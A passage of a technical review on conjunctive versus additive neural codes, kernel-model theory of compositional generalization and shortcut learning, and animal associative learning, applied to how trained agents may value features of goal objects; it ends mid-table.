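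The score of 0.96 suggests that shattering dimensionality may not be very informative about artificial policies. Their units usually have no noise, so even a tiny conjunctive component can make XOR decodable. The ratio *ν*, or a direct test of generalization, would better show how a policy treats an unfamiliar combination.

### A rule learned from scratch

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from monkeys that already knew their task, which leaves open how the code developed. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, followed two macaques from their first session with a new rule. Each trial showed a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (a square or a diamond). A reward followed a blue square or a green diamond but not the other two combinations, so only the XOR of colour and shape predicted reward. The shapes could also be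 narrow or wide, but width did not affect the reward.

The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen. Looking away ended the trial, and they did this increasingly often when no reward was coming, which showed that they were learning. The researchers recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during this first experiment and divided the sessions into four stages. The table compares how well a linear decoder could recover each variable in the first and last stages.

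| Variable | Predicts the reward? | Change in decoding | One-sided *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Only together with shape | Fell | 0.029 |
| Shape | Only together with colour | Fell | <0.001 |
| Width | No | Fell | 0.032 |
| XOR of colour and shape | Yes | No clear change | 0.813 |

The evidence is strongest for shape; for colour and width, two-sided tests would have given *P* values of roughly 0.06. But the overall measures also changed as expected. Average decoding accuracy over the 35 equal splits fell, and the share of variance along the main direction of activity rose from 0.466 to 0.581.

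Wójcik and colleagues also estimated each neuron's coefficients for colour, shape and XOR, which correspond to *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃. In the first stage, all three coefficients looked like random draws with equal variance. By the last stage, they had moved towards a "minimal" code, in which neurons respond only to XOR.

As the monkeys learned, the dimensionality of their code fell but its conjunctive share grew. Responses to the conjunction of colour and shape survived because the task required them, while the separate responses to colour and shape faded. Low dimensionality is therefore not a reliable sign of additive coding.

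In this experiment, the XOR signal also predicts a reward, so neurons that appear to encode the combination may just reflect that the animal expects a reward or is preparing to drink it. Wójcik and colleagues partly addressed this by reanalysing older recordings from four monkeys that learned to report whether two shapes matched. That rule is also a form of XOR, but correct "match" and "non-match" answers both earned a reward. The code again moved towards the minimal one as the monkeys learned.

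Learning a task that needs XOR can produce units that respond to one combination of inputs rather than to XOR itself. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward. Many of the relevant neurons responded to a single type of trial, like the unit that responds only to red crosses. Relatively few of these neurons together encoded the direction of the reward accurately.

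### The same rule with new colours

In their second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues added pink and khaki. One new colour meant the same as blue and the other meant the same as green, and trials with old and new colours were mixed at random. Before the shape appeared, the monkeys needed to know only which of the two meanings applied, which the researchers call the context. Whether the colour came from the old or new pair did not matter, and neither did the combination of pair and context. The monkeys could not yet predict a reward, so reward expectation could not explain the results.

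Decoding of the colour pair fell during learning (*P* < 0.001), as did decoding of its combination with context (*P* = 0.023), while decoding of context stayed about the same. The change was less direct than in the first experiment. At first, many neurons mainly distinguished new colours from old ones, perhaps because of novelty. In the second stage, the coefficients looked random, and they then moved towards a code for context alone.

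Generalization improved at the same time. Initially, a neuron's preference between blue and green was not significantly correlated with its preference between pink and khaki (*r* = −0.15). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37. By then, a decoder fitted to one pair also worked on the other, almost as well as one fitted to both. The monkeys also began to anticipate unrewarded trials sooner with the new colours than in the first experiment, although general familiarity with the procedure could have helped.

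The second experiment is closer to the problem of incidental features, because the colour pair was incidental and context was relevant. Learning removed much of the conjunction between them. In the first experiment, learning preserved a conjunction that the task needed. Learning therefore seems to adapt conjunctive coding to the task rather than generally remove it. But the monkeys could learn that the colour pair was irrelevant only because both pairs appeared with both meanings.

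Both experiments used the same two animals and one type of rule. The electrodes were moved to new neurons before each session, so the results show changes in the population, and nobody observed an individual neuron losing its response to colour. Wójcik and colleagues don't expect every task to simplify the code. Rigotti and colleagues found the maximum possible dimensionality in the prefrontal activity of monkeys that had learned their task in parts and had to switch between two types of test. In a task like that, it may be worth keeping information that is useless now but will soon matter again.

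### Why unneeded information fades

A network can learn a rule and still encode information the rule doesn't need. Wójcik and colleagues trained simulated networks of 400 units, some with a penalty on activity and some without. The penalized networks converged on the minimal code, while the others solved the task but kept their random mixture. The networks received XOR as a ready-made input, so the simulation shows which information the units retain, but not how they compute a combination.

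Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for additive codes in *Disentanglement with biological constraints*. If activity can't be negative and uses energy, the code that uses the least energy has units that each respond to one feature. Suppose two features each range from −1 to 1. A unit that takes 0.8 times one feature minus 0.6 times the other needs a baseline activity of 1.4 to avoid going negative, while a single-feature unit with the same variance needs a baseline of only 1. The proof requires the features to vary independently. If yellow and line always occur together in training, the network has no such reason to give them separate units.

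These results make it risky to assume that a policy network will lose incidental information as the monkeys did. Policy training often has no explicit penalty on activity, and without one, random mixtures can persist indefinitely if they don't reduce reward.

### Networks that keep their features and networks that change them

Researchers distinguish two regimes in which a network can learn. In the kernel (or lazy) regime, the internal features barely change from their random starting point, and training mostly adjusts the readout. This regime is named after the kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that determines what such a network learns. In the feature-learning (or rich) regime, the internal features adapt to the task.

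In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) moved networks between the lazy and rich regimes by changing the size of the initial random weights. The networks received images of a blurred blob and were trained to judge its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Networks with large initial weights were in the lazy regime and learned up to ten times faster. They represented both positions in both contexts, in an arrangement that resembled the inputs.

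Networks with small initial weights ("rich" networks) learned more slowly than those with large ones ("lazy" networks), but they compressed the irrelevant position in each context and coped better with noisy images. They still performed perfectly with only three of the six main directions of their activity kept, while the lazy networks needed eight of nine.

The rich code was again conjunctive where the task required it. Up to about 60% of its units were active in only one context. In the other context, the context input pushed their total input below zero, where a rectified unit outputs nothing. Within its own context, each of these units responded mostly to the relevant position. Silencing them reduced accuracy to about 70%, while silencing the other units did not lower accuracy.

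The code a network learns depends on other training settings as well as its initial weights. Flesch and colleagues obtained the rich solution from large initial weights by penalizing large weights during training. Two policies with the same architecture and reward could therefore end up with different codes because of training settings unrelated to the goal.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in people, who judged pictures of trees by how leafy they were in one context and how branchy they were in the other. After training, brain scans showed that frontal and parietal areas compressed the irrelevant feature. The irrelevant feature also affected choices less in people who showed this pattern more strongly. The evidence that the human code was low-dimensional is weaker. It took 15 to 19 components to capture 95% of the variance in the frontal and parietal areas, compared with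 9 in early visual cortex, although a few components were enough to reveal the compression. Only one of two macaques recorded during a similar task with colour and motion clearly showed the pattern. Flesch and colleagues later corrected the figures for these recordings because the colour and motion labels had been switched.

### How many tasks an abstract code needs

Feature learning alone does not guarantee an abstract code. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, gave networks inputs that depended on five underlying variables, scrambled into a highly conjunctive code with nearly 200 dimensions. Each task divided the inputs into two categories with a flat boundary in the space of the five variables. A network trained on one task collapsed its code onto a single dimension that encoded little besides the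 answer to that task. An abstract code began to form with two tasks, and with eight, decoders fitted on half of the space were more than 90% accurate on the other half.

This happens because all of the tasks depend on the same few variables. A network can produce many different answers by strengthening one shared representation of those variables, which is easier than learning a separate solution for each task. This doesn't work if the tasks lack that common structure. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to a category at random, the networks did not develop a strongly abstract code, however many of these tasks they learned. But 15 tasks with flat boundaries were enough to keep the code abstract even when the networks also learned 45 grid tasks.

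Yang and colleagues work out how abstraction develops during training in a simple case with two features. Their network is linear, all four combinations are equally common, and the readout is always the best one for the current features. By the end of training, the abstraction score of the hidden layer is

*α* = (1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ))/(1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)),

where *ν*ₓ is the ratio of the conjunctive component to the shape component in the inputs, and *ν*ᵧ is the same ratio in the outputs that the network has to produce. If either is zero, the final code is perfectly abstract. Suppose instead that the inputs have one unit per object, so *ν*ₓ is 1, and *ν*ᵧ is 1/4. The final score is then 1/3. A conjunctive code thus persists in this model when both the inputs and the task favour it.

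The formula does not apply unchanged to rectified units, which are common in policy networks. Yang and colleagues found that abstraction in these networks depends less on the task and more on the inputs. Rectification also makes a layer's activity less abstract than the sums that feed into it. They found evidence of this effect in DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model, where removing the nonlinear step made probes generalize better. Depth helps in their theory, but the score of a deep image network they trained did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

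### Few stimuli and varied scenes

The monkeys may be a poor model for a trained policy, because they saw eight conditions hundreds of times each, while a policy may encounter thousands of different scenes. Johnston and Fusi give this concern some support by comparing the collapse of their single-task networks to distortions seen in animals overtrained on one task. Weeks of practice with a single rule may account for much of the shrinking that Wójcik and colleagues found in the code.

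Mixed selectivity also appears outside such tasks. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from people who used a joystick to chase prey and avoid predators in a virtual world. Hippocampal neurons responded to mixtures of the positions of the player, the prey and the predator, as well as where the player was looking. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* similarly links linearly mixed neurons to generalization during social interactions. These studies make it less likely that overtraining produces the mixed codes that generalize, but they did not follow the codes from the start of learning.

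Johnston and Fusi also obtained abstract codes from pictures of chairs and simple shapes, after an image-recognition network had processed them. Networks trained with reinforcement learning on about ten tasks developed abstract codes too, although they learned some of the tasks unreliably. Training a policy to seek only one kind of object puts much less pressure on it to develop such a code.

The type of feedback may matter too. In *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity*, people learned to judge combinations of colour and orientation. Some received feedback on each feature, and others received only global feedback. The study attributes the benefits of global feedback to conjunctive neurons, even though an additive code would have been enough for the task. The evidence is mixed, however, because the two groups were equally accurate on average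 in a later XOR task. A reward for reaching a yellow line is also global feedback, since it does not indicate whether it was given for the line's colour or its shape.

Varied training scenes help only if they vary the relevant features. The yellow-line agents' mazes varied in many ways, but the goal always had the same colour and shape, whereas the monkeys saw every combination of colour and shape from the first session.

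## What a code implies for unseen combinations

Training on yellow lines determines the value of a yellow line, but not how much of that value comes from yellow, from lines or from the pairing. The theory of kernel models describes how a learning system divides this value. Kernel models are simple systems that fit a readout to fixed features, so we can calculate the value they give to combinations missing from their training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, applied this theory to objects made of separate features, such as a colour and a shape.

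### Kernels and the smallest weights

A kernel is a table of similarities between inputs. The similarity of two objects is the product of the activities they evoke in each unit, summed over all units. Suppose a code has four units, for red, blue, cross and circle, and each is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. A red cross then has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1 with a red circle or a blue cross, and 0 with a blue circle. If the code instead has one unit per object, a red cross has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with every other object.

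The kernel determines what a readout learns. Suppose the weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes them in small steps that reduce the squared error on the training objects. Each step adds multiples of the activity patterns that the training objects evoke. The final weights are therefore a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by some number *q*, and the output for any object *x* is

*f*(*x*) = *q*₁*K*(*x*, *x*₁) + *q*₂*K*(*x*, *x*₂) + … + *q*ₙ*K*(*x*, *x*ₙ),

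where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the training objects and *K* is the kernel. A new object gets its value from the training objects it resembles.

If a code has more units than there are training objects, many sets of weights can fit the training data perfectly. Any two of these sets differ by weights that add nothing to the output for any training object. Gradient descent from zero never adds such weights, because each update is a sum of scaled training patterns. It therefore ends at the weights that fit with the smallest sum of squares. The reward doesn't determine which of the fitting policies is learned, so the result depends on which weights are smallest, and that depends on the code.

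This account is exact for a readout from fixed features. It also approximates whole networks in the kernel regime, where the internal features barely change during training.

### Adding up familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two objects depends only on how many features they share. If the inputs to a very wide network with random weights have this property, so do the activities in its layers.

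Their main theorem is that a kernel model's output for an object is a sum of values, one for each feature and each combination of features that the object shares with at least one training object. With two features, the output for a training object is

*f* = *f*₁(colour) + *f*₂(shape) + *f*₁₂(colour and shape),

plus a constant that is the same for all objects. For a new combination of familiar features, the last term vanishes and the output is *f*₁ + *f*₂. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

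The proof splits each similarity into a baseline that all pairs of objects share, an amount for a matching colour, an amount for a matching shape, and an extra amount if both match. The value of a red cross then has a colour part, which sums the multipliers *q* of all red training objects, a shape part, which does the same for all crosses, and a pair part, which does the same for red crosses. If training contained no red crosses, the pair part is zero.

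The theorem limits only how a model generalizes. If the pair part is not zero, the model can fit any training values, including XOR, but it can't apply a rule like XOR to new pairs. For example, a kernel model that learns that A ranks above B and B above C can infer that A ranks above C, because it can give each item a value and subtract. But if it learns that A belongs with B and B with C, it can't infer that A belongs with C, because whether two items match is not a sum of one value for each item.

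With three features, the model can also use pairs of features. If training included yellow lines and large lines, but never a large yellow line, the value of a large yellow line can include one part for "yellow line" and another for "large line". Only the combinations that never occurred in training are missing from that value.

### Measuring the shares

The theorem says which values a model adds up, but not how large they are. That depends on how strongly the code represents each combination, which Lippl and Stachenfeld measure by representational salience. They write it *S*(*k*;*C*) for a combination of *k* out of *C* features. For two features, let *K*₀, *K*₁ and *K*₂ be the similarities of objects that share no feature, one feature and both features. Then

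*S*(1;2) = (*K*₁ − *K*₀)/(*K*₂ − *K*₀) and *S*(2;2) = 1 − 2*S*(1;2).

*S*(1;2) is the share of each single feature, and it counts twice because there are two features. *S*(2;2) is the share of the pair. In an additive code with equally strong features, *S*(1;2) is 0.5 and *S*(2;2) is 0. In a code with one unit per object, *S*(1;2) is 0 and *S*(2;2) is 1.

Yang and colleagues' abstraction score uses *ν*, the ratio of the conjunctive component to the shape component. For the four coloured shapes, *ν* equals *S*(2;2), so the two lines of research use the same measure of conjunctive coding, at least when colour and shape are equally salient.

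In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) put the pair's share at about 0.15 for a network with one layer of rectified units and random weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as such networks get deeper, the share of the full combination approaches 1. An extremely deep random network would therefore act as a lookup table, which memorizes the training objects and gives the readout no information about new ones.

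### The memorization leak

In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a model receives two symbols, which stand for numbers from −4 to 4, and learns to output their sum. Training includes every pair in which at least one symbol belongs to a small set of *p* symbols. If the set contains only the symbol for 0, the model trains on 0 + 3 and −2 + 0, but not on −2 + 3.

Adding is an ideal task for a kernel model, since the right answer is a sum of one value per symbol. Yet the model gets the new pairs wrong. If the numbers average to zero, both overall and within the small set, its output for a new pair is *m*(*v*₁ + *v*₂), where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two numbers and

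*m* = *pS*/(1 + (*p* − 2)*S*), with *S* = *S*(1;2).

To derive this, set *K*₀ to 0 and *K*₂ to 1, so that *K*₁ is *S*. Take a number *v* outside the small set, which occurs in training with *p* partners, and let *b* be the sum of the multipliers *q* for those *p* pairs. The output for *v* and a partner *w* has three parts: *Sb* from the pairs that contain *v*, a similar amount from the pairs that contain *w*, and an extra (1 − 2*S*)*q* from the pair itself. Together they must equal *v* + *w*. When we add up these equations for all *p* partners, everything that depends on *w* cancels, which leaves

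*pSb* + (1 − 2*S*)*b* = *pv*.

So *b* is *pv*/(1 + (*p* − 2)*S*). A new pair shares only one symbol with any training pair, so its output is *S* times the sum of the two *b*'s, which is *m*(*v*₁ + *v*₂).

The table gives *m* for a few cases.

| *S*(1;2) | Share of the pair | *p* = 1 | *p* = 3 | *p* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

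With *S* = 0.4 and one training partner, the model outputs 4 for an unseen pair when the right answer is 6. This shortfall is the memorization leak. Training assigns part of each answer to the specific pair of symbols, because spreading the answer over all available parts keeps the weights small. A new pair lacks that part, so even a fairly small conjunctive share, 0.2 in this example, reduces the output by a third.

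More partners reduce the leak because a single symbol's value is useful with every partner, while a pair's value is useful only for that pair. The range of the training numbers doesn't matter. A model trained with −4 and 4 does no better than one trained with −1 and 1, even though the first only has to interpolate and the second has to extrapolate.

With one partner, *m* is *S*/(1 − *S*), which equals Yang and colleagues' abstraction score. A readout that learns to output 1 for red crosses and −1 for red circles will output *m* for blue crosses and −*m* for blue circles. If *S* is 0.4, those outputs are 0.67 and −0.67. The readout still classifies every object correctly, but its margin is smaller for blue objects, so noise is more likely to cause errors on them.

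### Shortcut bias

The memorization leak shrinks the model's answers but keeps their direction correct, while the second failure that Lippl and Stachenfeld found can reverse them. It occurs in a task where a context determines which of two features matters. In context 1, the first feature determines whether the right answer is A or B, and in context 2, the second feature does. Each feature has six values, three of which indicate A and three B. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case where the first feature indicates B and the second indicates A.

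| First feature | Second feature | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | Training |
| A | B | A | B | Training |
| B | B | B | B | Training |
| B | A | B | A | Test |

In training, the answer is A in two thirds of the context 1 cases and B in two thirds of the context 2 cases. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training cases right by using only the context, and memorize the rest. This shortcut gives the wrong answer in every test case.

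Kernel models can solve the task in principle, because they need only pairs of context and feature, and each context occurred in training with each value of both features. Whether they do depends on the code. Each model got either all or none of the test cases right. The models that succeeded had a high *S*(2;3) (the share of a pair of features) relative to *S*(1;3) (the share of a single feature). Those that failed had large weights on context alone and on the combination of all three features, as expected from a shortcut with memorized exceptions. When training left out fewer cases, so that context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, almost all codes led to the right rule.

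More conjunctive coding thus does not always hurt generalization. Coding pairs helped here because the rule depended on pairs, while coding the full combination only helped the models memorize.

A smaller example shows how an incidental feature can become a shortcut. Suppose crosses are worth 1 and circles −1, *S* is 0.4, and there is no baseline similarity. A model trained on a red cross and a red circle gives a blue cross a value of 0.67. If we add a blue circle to training, the value of the blue cross falls to 0.47, further from the correct value of 1, even though the new object fits the intended rule. Colour now predicts two of the three training values, so the model partly relies on it, and being blue lowers the cross's value.

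Models also tend to learn shortcuts early. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, break a kernel model's output into components that the model learns independently. The error in each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−*ηλt*), where *t* is time, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the component's eigenvalue, which measures how large the component is in the kernel. Features that most training examples share tend to have large eigenvalues, so the model learns them quickly. Lim and colleagues prove this for linear networks. They also show that these features can keep a larger influence on the output after training if the examples within each group vary enough. Their experiments with image datasets, in which a feature such as the background matched the label in about 95% of training images, suggest the same holds for nonlinear networks, including ResNet-18,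 a standard image-recognition network.

### Tests on larger networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested their predictions on convolutional networks, residual networks (ResNets) and vision transformers, training all layers. They replaced the symbols with pictures of handwritten digits for the convolutional networks and photographs of objects for the other two. Each category of picture stood for a number or a feature value.

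On the addition task, all three types of network underestimated the sums of new pairs by a roughly constant factor, as predicted, although the relationship was noisier for ResNets and vision transformers. The leak also shrank as the number of training partners grew. It usually made no difference whether the networks had to go beyond the range of the training numbers, but there was an exception with four training partners.

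The most informative test changed the code itself by placing the two digits on top of each other or further apart. When the digits were closer, an intermediate layer of the convolutional networks coded them more conjunctively, and the leak was larger. Closer digits did not consistently reduce accuracy on familiar pairs, so the task had not simply become harder. This is good evidence that conjunctive coding affects generalization, although moving the digits could also have changed other things. The effect was much weaker in the vision transformers.

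On the context task, all three types of network did better than chance when training left out few cases. They did worse than chance in the hardest version, apparently because they had learned the shortcut.

In the convolutional networks, a higher *S*(1;2) at the start of training generally went with a smaller leak, as the theory predicted, but the size of the leak did not match the formula. The networks' kernel also changed considerably during training, so they were not in the kernel regime.

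The formula was less accurate for codes in which some values of a feature resemble each other more than others. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to represent features such as shape and position separately. Readouts from these models were still roughly additive on new combinations, but *S*(1;2) did not predict how well they added. Simulated codes with random similarities followed the formula on average, but individual codes differed widely from it, which is a serious weakness when forecasting what a particular policy will do.

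Cheng and Lippl extended the theory to rules with exceptions and tested it on language models. The models learned a ranking of nine items from comparisons between neighbours, plus one exception, in which the sixth item beat the fourth. In the theory, a kernel model gives each item a rank, compares new pairs by subtracting ranks, and stores the exception in a pair term. But the exception distorts the ranks. If the code is too conjunctive, or a penalty on large weights is too strong, the model can wrongly predict that the seventh item beats the third, even though neither is part of the exception.

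The researchers finetuned four language models with between one and four billion parameters on such rankings, posed as questions about sports teams or poker hands. The models usually ranked two items correctly when both came before or both came after the exception. Comparisons across the exception were much less reliable, and some models got them wrong more often than chance. When the researchers trained only a readout and increased the penalty on its weights, the comparison between the third and seventh items became systematically wrong, as the theory predicts. Kernel theory therefore seems useful for finetuned language models too, at least on simple tasks.

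### What a red cross implies about a goal

Neither of these papers is about agents' goals. The following illustration extends the theory to them, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an agent learns that a red cross has a value of 1 and learns about no other object. The readout's weights start at zero, and objects that share no features have zero similarity. Let *a*₁ be the share of the code due to colour, *a*₂ the share due to shape and *a*₁₂ the share due to the pair, so that *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₁₂ = 1. Unlike *S*(1;2), these shares allow one feature to be more salient than the other, and the theorem still applies.

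The red cross is the only training object, so the value of any object is its similarity to the red cross. The table shows these values for three codes, with each code's shares of colour, shape and pair listed in that order.

| Object | Value | Code 1 (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Code 2 (0.25, 0.15, 0.6) | Code 3 (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | *a*₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
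| Blue cross | *a*₂ | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent divides the value of the red cross among its parts in proportion to their shares, because this gives the smallest sum of squared weights. Assigning a value *v* to a part with share *a* requires weights whose squares add up to *v*²/*a*. With code 1, assigning the whole value of 1 to colour would give a sum of 1/0.5 = 2, while dividing it in proportion gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.

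The balance between *a*₁ and *a*₂ determines which partial match the agent prefers. With codes 1 and 2, it prefers the red circle, and with code 3, the blue cross. The conjunctive share determines how much value the partial matches receive. If the agent were also offered a different reward worth 0.4, it would still choose the red circle with code 1, but not with code 2. We therefore can't predict which feature an agent will follow just from knowing that its code is highly conjunctive, but the agent will probably be less drawn to any object that matches only in part.

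Training on more colours shifts the value towards shape. If the agent learns that crosses in *n* different colours, including red, are all worth 1, then a cross in a new colour is worth *na*₂/(1 + (*n* − 1)*a*₂) and a red circle is worth *a*₁/(1 + (*n* − 1)*a*₂). With code 1 and three colours, the cross is worth 0.56 and the red circle 0.31, so the preference has reversed. The reversal occurs once *na*₂ is greater than *a*₁, which for code 1 takes only two colours. More variation is needed to overcome a more salient incidental feature.

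The assumption that unrelated objects have no similarity is unrealistic. Rectified units are never negative, so even very different objects usually have some similarity. If this baseline is as large as all the other shares together, code 1 gives the red circle a value of 0.75, the blue cross 0.65 and the blue circle 0.5. The ranking is the same, but the agent now assigns some value to every object. Learning that some objects are worthless counteracts this. If the agent also learns that the blue circle is worth 0, it values the red circle at 0.57 and the blue cross at 0.37, which restores the original difference of 0.2.

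The shares depend on the input and the architecture. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that if one of two features is more salient in the input, it increasingly dominates as a random network gets deeper, so a small initial difference between colour and shape could become a strong preference. The function that units apply to their inputs also matters. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on paired images of a digit and an object, where either image predicted the label equally well. The researchers could steer the networks towards relying on either image by changing this function.

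### The minimum-degree result

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) contains a related result for inputs with many features, each either +1 or −1. Any function of such features is a sum of products of them, and its degree is the number of features in the longest product. For our coloured shapes, *c* and *s* have degree 1, and their product *cs* has degree 2.

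Many functions may fit the training data, and Abbe and colleagues define the minimum-degree interpolator as the one that puts as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on. They prove that a readout from many random units approaches this function as the number of input features grows, if the target depends on only a few of those features and the units are of a suitable type. This is again because long products require large weights. With *d* input features, the random units' average squared response to a product of *k* features falls roughly as 1/*dᵏ*.

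For example, suppose the target is *cs* and training never includes a blue circle, for which *c* and *s* are both −1. The lower-degree function *c* + *s* − 1 equals *cs* on the other three objects. A model that learns it outputs −3 for a blue circle instead of the correct 1. In experiments with 15 features, both a random-feature model and a transformer learned almost exactly this function. The kernel theory also gives −3 for an additive code. For a moderately conjunctive code, with *S*(1;2) = 0.4 and no baseline similarity, it gives about −1.6, a smaller error in the same direction.

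For goals, the result suggests that value will attach to single features rather than pairs, but it doesn't determine which feature will matter more. If a red cross is worth 1 and a blue circle 0, the minimum-degree function is 1/2 + (*c* + *s*)/4, which gives 0.5 to both the red circle and the blue cross. If training contains only red crosses, the minimum-degree function is constant and gives every object a value of 1, which is the extreme case of a large baseline similarity.

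The bias towards low degree is common but not universal. Abbe and colleagues found that ordinary multilayer networks kept some of the higher-degree product. So did some transformers that processed the features in order without explicit information about their positions. In two of eight versions of a task, about half of the learned function was a product that a single feature could have replaced.

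Features with more than two values can also break the rule. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) analyse a random-feature model whose target is always 1 and whose training data fix one feature, *x*₁, at 1. The minimum-degree solution ignores *x*₁, but with one type of unit the model learns 0.6 + 0.4*x*₁, so its output depends on *x*₁ even though the target does not.

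### Networks that learn features

Networks that learn their features can generalize in ways that kernel theory, which assumes fixed features, rules out. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks to judge whether two items belong to the same group, a task on which kernel models can't generalize to new pairs. Networks in the feature-learning regime succeeded. Their units had learned to respond identically to items from the same group, so what the networks learned about one item carried over to the rest of its group.

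Feature learning can also remove the memorization leak. When training on the addition task included −4 and 4, feature-learning networks added new pairs perfectly, although the kernel formula predicts a leak. When 0 was the only partner in training, they still underestimated the sums. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that learned features also ease the conflict between applying a rule and memorizing individual facts. Part of the conflict remained in a two-layer image network, but a four-layer network could generalize well and still recall the facts.

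Shortcuts seem harder to escape. Feature-learning networks failed the hardest version of the context task in the same way as kernel models. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a more general result for networks with one hidden layer of rectified units, in which both layers learn. The correct answer is the XOR of two features, but a third feature matches it in almost all training cases. The network learns this shortcut first, and the better it learns the shortcut, the more slowly it learns XOR. Its accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut works and 0% where it doesn't, even with about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

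The proof assumes that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare as the number of input features grows. Preliminary experiments suggest that if exceptions instead make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns XOR too but doesn't forget the shortcut. An incidental feature could therefore keep influencing an agent's choices after the agent has learned the intended goal.

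All of these results are about supervised learning, where someone chooses the training examples and provides the right answer for each. A reinforcement-learning agent influences its own training data through exploration. If it prefers red early on, it may visit more red objects and learn less about the others. This could strengthen the preference, or correct it if the red objects turn out to be worthless. The agent also learns from delayed rewards, and its policy reads out actions rather than the values of objects. Which of two objects in a maze it moves toward may depend on how far away they are. The shares in a policy's code are still a reasonable starting point for predicting its preferences, but extending the supervised results to agents is an inference.

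## Whether agents value features or whole objects

When an animal finds food at a red cross, it could attach value to red and to crosses separately, or to red crosses as a whole. Psychologists' two main theories about this correspond to different amounts of conjunctive coding. The first, that animals value features separately, closely resembles a recent model that predicts which objects maze-solving agents will pursue after training.

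### Value in the features

Most of the evidence comes from Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, signals an important event, such as food or a shock. The strength of the animal's response to the tone indicates how much it has learned. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, describe the theory that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972 as the most influential account of this learning. Each stimulus has an associative strength, *V*, and a trial changes the strength of stimulus A by

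Δ*V*ₐ = *αβ*(*λ* − *V*ₜ).

*λ* is the total strength that the food or shock can support, and *V*ₜ is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. The learning rates *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and depend on how noticeable the stimulus is and on the event that follows. The error in brackets is the same for every stimulus on the trial, and learning stops when their strengths add up to *λ*.

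Gradient descent on a readout of an additive code follows the same rule. A feature that evokes activity *x* and has weight *w* contributes *wx* to the total. Each step changes *w* in proportion to *x* times the error. The contribution therefore changes in proportion to *x*² times the error, so *x*² plays the role of *α*.

This theory explains overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a stimulus because another one accompanies it. If a light and a tone are equally noticeable and always occur together, each ends up with a strength of *λ*/2, whereas either would have reached *λ* alone. If one is more noticeable, its strength ends up above *λ*/2. Training on yellow lines resembles an overshadowing experiment, with yellow and line as the two stimuli.

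The theory also explains blocking. In an experiment Kamin reported in 1969, rats first learned that one stimulus signalled a shock. That stimulus then appeared with a second one, followed by the same shock, and the rats learned very little about the second. The first stimulus already had a strength close to *λ*, so almost no error was left to learn from. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* points out that a less noticeable cue can therefore dominate a more noticeable one if the animal learned about the less noticeable cue first.

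Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is, but it is probably a real effect that experiments can easily miss. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it, which Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes partly to their choice of stimuli and their reliance on a single control procedure. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* found the effect in mice, but a visual cue blocked another cue only after prolonged training, even though the mice already responded to it fully before then.

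### Value in whole patterns

In Pearce's configural theory, an animal represents everything present on a trial as one pattern, and this pattern acquires a single strength, *E*. A new pattern has no strength of its own, but it evokes a response if it resembles a pattern the animal has learned about. If two patterns have *N*₁ and *N*₂ elements and *N*₁₂ elements in common, their similarity is *N*₁₂²/(*N*₁*N*₂). The similarity is 1/2 between a light and a light with a tone, and 1/4 between a red cross and a red circle.

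A trial with pattern P changes its strength by

Δ*E*ₚ = *β*(*λ* − *E*ₚ − *G*ₚ),

where *G*ₚ is the strength that spreads to P from other patterns, each multiplied by its similarity to P. The table compares the responses that the two theories predict for equally noticeable stimuli A and B, if each stage of training continues until learning stops.

| Training | Test | Rescorla–Wagner | Pearce |
|---|---|---|---|
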